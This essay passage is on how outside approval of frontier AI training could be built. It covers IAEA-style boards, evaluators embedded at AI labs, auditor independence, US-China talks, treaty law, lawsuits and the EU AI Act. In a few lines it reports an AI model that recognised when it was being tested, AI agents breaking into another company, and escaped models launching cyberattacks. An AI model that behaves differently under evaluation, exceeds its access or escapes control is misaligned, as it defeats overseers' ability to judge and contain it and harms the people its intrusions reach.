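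State governments have more freedom because the ruling concerns the federal executive. A state could create a training board with protected members, but the board would have little power over clusters in other states, and Congress could override it.

### Two kinds of seats at the atomic agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors combines two methods of selection. Its founders wanted the states that knew most about nuclear technology to have a strong voice, but other states would hardly have accepted an agency run by those states alone. The Board has 35 members:

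- The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year. Under the agency's statute these are the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced state in any of eight world regions that the ten don't cover.
- The agency's General Conference, where each member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each region gets a set share of these seats.

No member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

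The effect of this mixture depends on the voting rule. If all 35 members vote, a simple majority is 18, so the 22 elected states could win without any of the 13 advanced ones. A two-thirds majority is 24, so the elected states would need at least two advanced states, and the advanced states would need at least 11 elected ones. According to Forethought, the Board uses the two-thirds rule for the budget, the choice of Director General and the reconsideration of rejected amendments. An AI agency that copied the Board would do well to use it for training runs too, so that neither the countries with the clusters nor those without them could approve a run alone.

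Deciding who counts as advanced is partly political. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid. States would likewise argue over whether "advanced in AI" meant owning chips, making them or training the best models. The outgoing Board makes the choice, which gives its current members an advantage.

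The IAEA's governors aren't independent experts. They represent governments, which can instruct or recall them, and they depend on the agency's inspectors for technical evidence. This division of work would suit an AI agency fairly well. But the countries with the most nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, whereas an AI agency would mostly be judging the United States and China. On a board like the IAEA's, each would have one of 35 votes on its own training runs, and neither seems likely to agree to that.

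### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI companies have meanwhile started to select their own outside evaluators. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI executives signed later in September, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

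Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic gave access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and must not own shares in the company they evaluate.

METR has much better access than outside testers have usually had. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it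 covers.

These terms are better than those the companies first wanted. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two anonymous sources who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. But the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

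RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on the Reuters reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained intact. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed a letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

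None of these evaluators can stop a training run. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the evaluators' main power is to publish what they find. A critical report could embarrass a company or prompt a government to act. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

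### Choosing and paying the judges

A law could turn the evaluators into approvers by requiring their consent before each large run. The way companies choose them would then become a much bigger problem. Suppose three evaluators are available, and each would wrongly approve an unsafe run 30% of the time. A company that could ask all three and use the most favourable answer would get approval with probability

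1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If a public body assigned one of them at random, the chance would be 30%. Illinois's law SB 315 lets companies choose their own auditors. From 2028 it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors will check compliance but will have no vote on training.

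Payment has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a financial interest in the industry's success. By its own account, even METR receives access and usage credits from companies it has assessed.

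There is good evidence that changing these arrangements works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI evaluation is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy.

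Making the evaluators government employees would not be enough to keep them independent. Amodei compares the evaluators in his plan to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study why its supervision had failed. He found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing this happen within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but Reuters reports that the AI companies are discussing rules to stop anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

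There may also be too few evaluators to rotate. ChinaTalk refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and giving each company a separate team of six would take 30 people with rare skills. If all five relied on METR, a flaw in its methods could mislead everyone at once, like the shared test in the nine-member example. METR's position gives it some bargaining power, though, because a company that fell out with it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement.

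New organisations have less of that power. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at that level while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company it is judging, even if some caution about a newcomer is understandable. An independent body that granted access and publication rights on fixed criteria would remove that reason.

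## What could be reached from present institutions

The evaluators now working inside AI companies can report on a training run but can't stop it. Similarly, the United States and China, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, but neither has accepted a limit on training.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, gives much the same account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. Sun (2026), in *How China and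 the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, instead calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that China's summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but that it didn't seem very interested.

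In the spring of 2026, the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at cyberattacks alarmed the US and Chinese governments, and officials discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the two countries would start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026, *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters*).

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments promised to hold the dialogue by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would count. The governments have also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,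 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

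He described that agreement in two ways. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans must take part in "any military decisions", but also that AI must not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so none settles which description is accurate. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

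Presidents Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the expected topics, along with trade and Taiwan, but mentions only tariffs as a possible result.

### How far this is from a limit on training

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | None |
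| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | None, since it restricts one use of finished models |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a dialogue | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A date for the dialogue, and a channel for incidents | One side might warn the other after a run went wrong |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Undefined "minimum guardrails", and a human role in military decisions | None until somebody defines the guardrails |

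None of these agreements specifies an approver, a compute threshold or a penalty. They also fall short of the staged plan that MIRI published in May, in which the two countries would start giving each other advance warning of large training runs before negotiating any limits. The incident channel would report an accident only after it had happened.

Adding advance notice of large training runs to the channel looks like the smallest step that would concern training itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in May 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. That agreement took effect the day they signed it. A similar agreement for AI could require notice of any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including its expected size and dates but not its code. Neither country could refuse the other's runs, but each would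 have to report its own or lie about them. Truthful reports would show each country how fast the other was moving.

The United States would first need its own companies to report their large training runs. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

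### What stands in the way

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and won't allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). But he also told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

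The two remarks are consistent if he objects mainly to international bodies and not to rules that he and Xi make themselves. In that case he might accept an agreement between two governments more readily than a UN agency. His condition about money is a bigger problem. Anthropic alone expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion before its listing, and much of that value must depend on investors expecting stronger models, so a serious limit on training would probably not meet his condition.

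Bessent makes a different argument for racing. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls the Chinese models that hackers use "dangerous" and says the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. This is reasonable for today's cyberattacks, but a lead doesn't protect against a model that its own developer can't control, the danger that most proposals for approving training runs address.

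Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American offer to limit a capability "as being a trap". Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, worries about a cycle of retaliation. American officials have restricted Chinese robots and considered security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese database reported a back door in Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

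Whether a limit would be a trap for China depends on where it was set. Under a freeze, in which each country promised to train nothing larger than its own largest model so far, the United States would keep its lead for good. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, both countries would face the same limit on new training, although American companies could keep using the better models they already had. China should therefore prefer a low common ceiling to a freeze, while an American government that wanted to stay ahead should prefer the freeze.

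Some American officials doubt that China is as uninterested in the race as it claims. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories complain about their lack of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. That could make a ceiling attractive to Beijing. Center thinks China might instead be tempted to let the Americans slow down over their own safety worries while it sold its models around the world. But he thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously.

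Chip controls make all this harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them again and included chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It has since announced its own export controls on some robots, effective 29 December.

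The controls also give Washington something to trade. If it licensed an extra million H100-equivalents in return for inspections, China's share of the world's compute would rise from about 10% to about 14%, still leaving it far behind. Those chips could carry the location checks that Congress is already considering. But every chip sold would help China if the agreement collapsed, and nothing in Bessent's remarks suggests that the administration wants such a bargain. The offer would appeal more to China before the next round of controls than after it.

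### A treaty or an executive agreement

If the two presidents agreed to limit training, Trump would have to choose a legal form for the agreement. The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. A party with 52 seats would then need 15 votes from senators outside the party.

The Senate's record on arms control treaties is mixed. New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, passed by 71 votes to 26 with the help of 13 Republicans. The treaty banning all nuclear tests failed in 1999 by 48 votes to 51. A Republican president might have a better chance than a Democrat of getting an AI treaty through the Senate, because Republican senators would find it harder to call their own president's deal weak.

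Senate consent to a treaty limiting AI training wouldn't by itself bind OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to private companies. A limit on training would need a similar law, since private companies do nearly all the training.

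A president could instead sign an executive agreement, which doesn't need a Senate vote. Most American international agreements take this form, and it would suit an agreement to give notice of training runs. It is more doubtful for a ceiling, because a 1961 law bars a president from committing the country to limit its "armaments" in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the authority of Congress. Training clusters aren't weapons in the ordinary sense, but an opponent could fairly point out that the armed forces use the models.

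Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers. In 1972 it did so for the five-year freeze on missile launchers that President Richard Nixon had negotiated with the Soviet Union. When voting on an agreement about training clusters, Congress could also pass the rules that companies would have to follow.

Without Congress, a president's power over American developers is uncertain. Biden based his reporting order on the Defense Production Act, a law meant mainly for directing industry in an emergency, and forbidding a training run would stretch that law much further than requiring a company to report one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman couldn't seize steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. If an executive order blocked a $200 billion training run, the company would have strong reason to sue, though it might hesitate to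 fight a president who also controlled its export licences.

A US president can leave an agreement that a predecessor signed. Donald Trump abandoned Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, which the Senate had never voted on, in 2018. But he also left a treaty with Russia in 2019 that the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5. Senate approval would therefore give China less security than it might seem to. The law that carried out a treaty would protect China better, because a president can't repeal a law alone.

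### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats won the congressional elections of November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. Some of its members want to go much further than any treaty now under discussion. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called that month for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027. Not all Democrats share her position.

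A law to license training runs would need a majority in the House and, under the Senate's usual rules, 60 Senate votes to end debate. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. No party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. Democrats would need many Republican legislators to join them, and about half of Republican voters do think AI is developing too fast.

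Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which it considered essential, on 1 January 2021, with 81 senators in favour. Attaching AI rules to such a bill would make a veto more politically damaging, although leaders of either party can remove provisions they dislike before the final vote.

*Trump v. Slaughter* would also be a problem for any licensing law, because the President could dismiss the officials who issued the licences. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the ceiling into the law, so that officials would have to enforce it but would have no licences to approve. The law could also let state attorneys general sue developers, which would make enforcement less dependent on the White House. Fixing the ceiling in law would be less flexible, however, because Congress would have to pass another law each time better algorithms made the ceiling too high.

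Congress could pass a smaller law that might help at once, an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to delay training runs for safety reasons. Without one, customers or rivals could sue Anthropic and OpenAI for restricting competition if the two agreed to delay their next runs. The exemption wouldn't force any company to slow down, so it might attract members who oppose licensing.

The administration's own plan is an accord it signed in September with six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

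Under the AI accord, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have reviewed its compliance. None of these people would have to approve a training run. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. A bill that did so would be much easier to pass than a Democratic licensing bill, and Congress could use it to require an auditor to approve each large run beforehand. That may be the most practical way to write outside approval into American law before 2029.

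### Asking a court to stop

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, an approach that requires neither Congress nor the President to act. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

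If they won, a judge would in effect have the power of approval over five companies, and could order them to stop or let them continue on conditions such as independent testing.

To sue under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it counted the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. A nonprofit that has diverted staff to deal with frontier AI could make a similar argument.

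The danger itself may be harder to prove in court. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because they feared it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. An appeals court rejected the case in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm doesn't count as a legal injury. Public Citizen and its allies have a stronger case on the facts. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, whereas Amodei himself puts the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 25%, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. Still, judges are usually reluctant to use an injunction to settle a question that Congress is debating, and the companies will probably argue that one state's law shouldn't control a national industry.

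An order would bind only the companies in the case. DeepSeek, in China, could keep training, and so could an American start-up that nobody had sued. A settlement seems more likely than a halt and might be more useful, because each company could accept outside approval of its large training runs under a court's supervision, knowing that four of its main rivals had accepted it too.

### What the European Commission can do

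The European Union's AI Act is already binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and it can ask for access to the source code to do so. If it has serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, about a twentieth of the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data center.

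The Act's one useful rule on training is that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The imagined cluster of 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, and its owner would know this before the run began. The Commission should therefore hear of a large run near its start, at least for a model the developer intends to sell in Europe.

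Regulators can't use the EU AI Act to forbid a training run. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Its preamble also suggests that a model used only inside a company may fall outside the Act, as long as that use isn't essential to a product the company sells and doesn't affect people's rights. The Act might therefore not cover a model kept in the laboratory to improve other models, which could be the most dangerous kind.

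The Commission still has some influence over training that it never approved, because the duty to assess risk covers risks that arise during development. A developer that wants to sell a model later must be able to show that it trained the model carefully. How much influence this gives the Commission depends on how much the developer values European customers compared with a few months' lead, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first might not value them very highly.

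To gain a real vote, the EU would have to amend the AI Act to require its consent before training. It could enforce this directly on the relatively few clusters in Europe, but for a cluster in Texas it could only bar the finished model from the EU market.

### Standards first

Robert Trager, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2023 plan to certify countries, has argued in *Foreign Affairs* for starting with an international body that sets standards. Such a body writes down what careful developers should do, but it has no inspectors and gives no orders. Governments decide whether to put its standards into law.

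Two international financial bodies set standards at very different speeds. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and it published its first 40 recommendations nine months later. Most countries now follow them, largely because banks avoid countries on the task force's lists. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began work after a German bank failed in 1974 and took until 1988 to agree on how much capital banks should hold.

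An AI body could write a standard that requires an outside evaluator to approve the safety case before anyone starts a training run above a certain size. If the United States and China each made the standard law, it would do much of what a licensing agency would do, without giving foreigners a vote. But each government would choose its own evaluators and could choose lenient ones. The testing practices that Bessent expects the two countries to share would be a natural place to begin, because Trump would find it hard to call an exchange of test methods globalist regulation.

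Amodei would begin with common standards among democracies and negotiate with China afterwards. Fewer governments would have to agree at first, and they already share intelligence with one another. But since the United States has most of the compute, any standard it didn't adopt would cover little of it.

The initiatives the United States has joined so far are about protecting technology. On 15 November, it and nine partners signed a declaration on securing sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners include Japan, South Korea and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the group is not limited to democracies. The same governments could add safety conditions for the clusters they protect, but nothing suggests that they plan to.

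Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency this month, wants to use the group to agree on common AI standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Few people know what the pact would contain. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and start with private talks. He would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

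I expect governments to agree on a standard sooner than a shared veto under any of these plans, because each can sign a standard without giving up its power to decide for itself.

### After a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and expect an emergency deal after a disaster. There is some historical support for this expectation.

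By June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The last round of negotiation took ten days, but the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft of the partial ban two months before the crisis. The crisis made leaders willing to sign an agreement that officials had already largely worked out.

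A convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents was in force six months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The convention on reactor safety took until 1996, and it still leaves licensing to national governments. AI diplomacy in 2026 has followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Alarm over Mythos and the summer's escapes led to an incident channel within months, but not to limits on training.

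Waiting for a disaster is also a gamble on which disaster comes first. Suppose that each year there is a probability a of an accident bad enough to force a deal but small enough to recover from, and a probability b of one that nobody can recover from. If both stay constant and are fairly small, the chance that the recoverable accident comes first is about

a ÷ (a + b)

With a = 20% and b = 2%, that is 91%. With both at 5%, it is only 50%. Nobody knows either number. An AI disaster might also lead governments to argue about blame instead of negotiating, especially if each suspected the other of causing it. A cyberattack by an escaped model could look very much like a deliberate attack by a government.

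In the meantime, governments can prepare the text of an agreement. Officials who had already agreed on a threshold, an inspection procedure and a list of clusters could give their leaders a finished draft as soon as the leaders wanted one. This requires few resources and commits nobody, so it is about the easiest thing to ask of the new dialogue. Center gives the negotiators similar advice. He doesn't expect a "mega treaty", but he thinks the two countries might cooperate on narrow security risks if they can verify what each side does.

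### Diplomatic time and AI time

Past agreements give some idea of how long the usual route takes. The last column of this table shows how much more a given amount of compute could do by the end of the process if algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate in MIRI's paper.

| Agreement | Began | In force | Months | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 | 1.7 times |
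| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 21 | 7 times |
| 1972 freeze on missile launchers | November 1969 | October 1972 | 35 | 25 times |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | October 1963 | 60 | 240 times |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | June 1988 | 79 | 1,400 times |

The lower rows extrapolate the trend too far to be reliable, but even the New START row shows a serious problem. Its negotiators needed 21 months, although they were replacing an earlier treaty and already had a common vocabulary and trained inspectors. If AI negotiations took as long, a limit that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by the end just to stop equally capable models. The largest site would become eight times as big over the same period if it kept doubling every seven months.

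Missile treaties dealt with weapons that changed slowly, but AI training clusters have grown quickly even during the talks on AI. Epoch AI's trend implies that the record for the largest single site grew about 16-fold between August 2024 and December 2026. In roughly the same period, the United States and China went from affirming human control of nuclear weapons to favouring AI guardrails that they haven't defined.

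Negotiators can save some time by scheduling automatic cuts to the threshold, or by letting a limit apply provisionally while legislatures debate it. Neither helps if leaders don't want a limit, and that reluctance caused most of the delay in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union walked out in 1983 and came back in 1985, and the two sides then finished the treaty in under three years.

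The fastest nuclear reductions were made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Similarly, either Trump or Xi could announce a six-month ceiling on training and offer to extend it if the other matched it.

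Bush and Gorbachev, however, were giving orders to their own armed forces. Xi has a good deal of informal power over Chinese companies, while Trump would need either the American developers' agreement or a law compelling them. He could probably get agreement from Amodei and Altman, who have both said they want a slower pace, but one holdout would be enough to make the others reconsider. A promise without inspections can also end without warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it must have been preparing for months.
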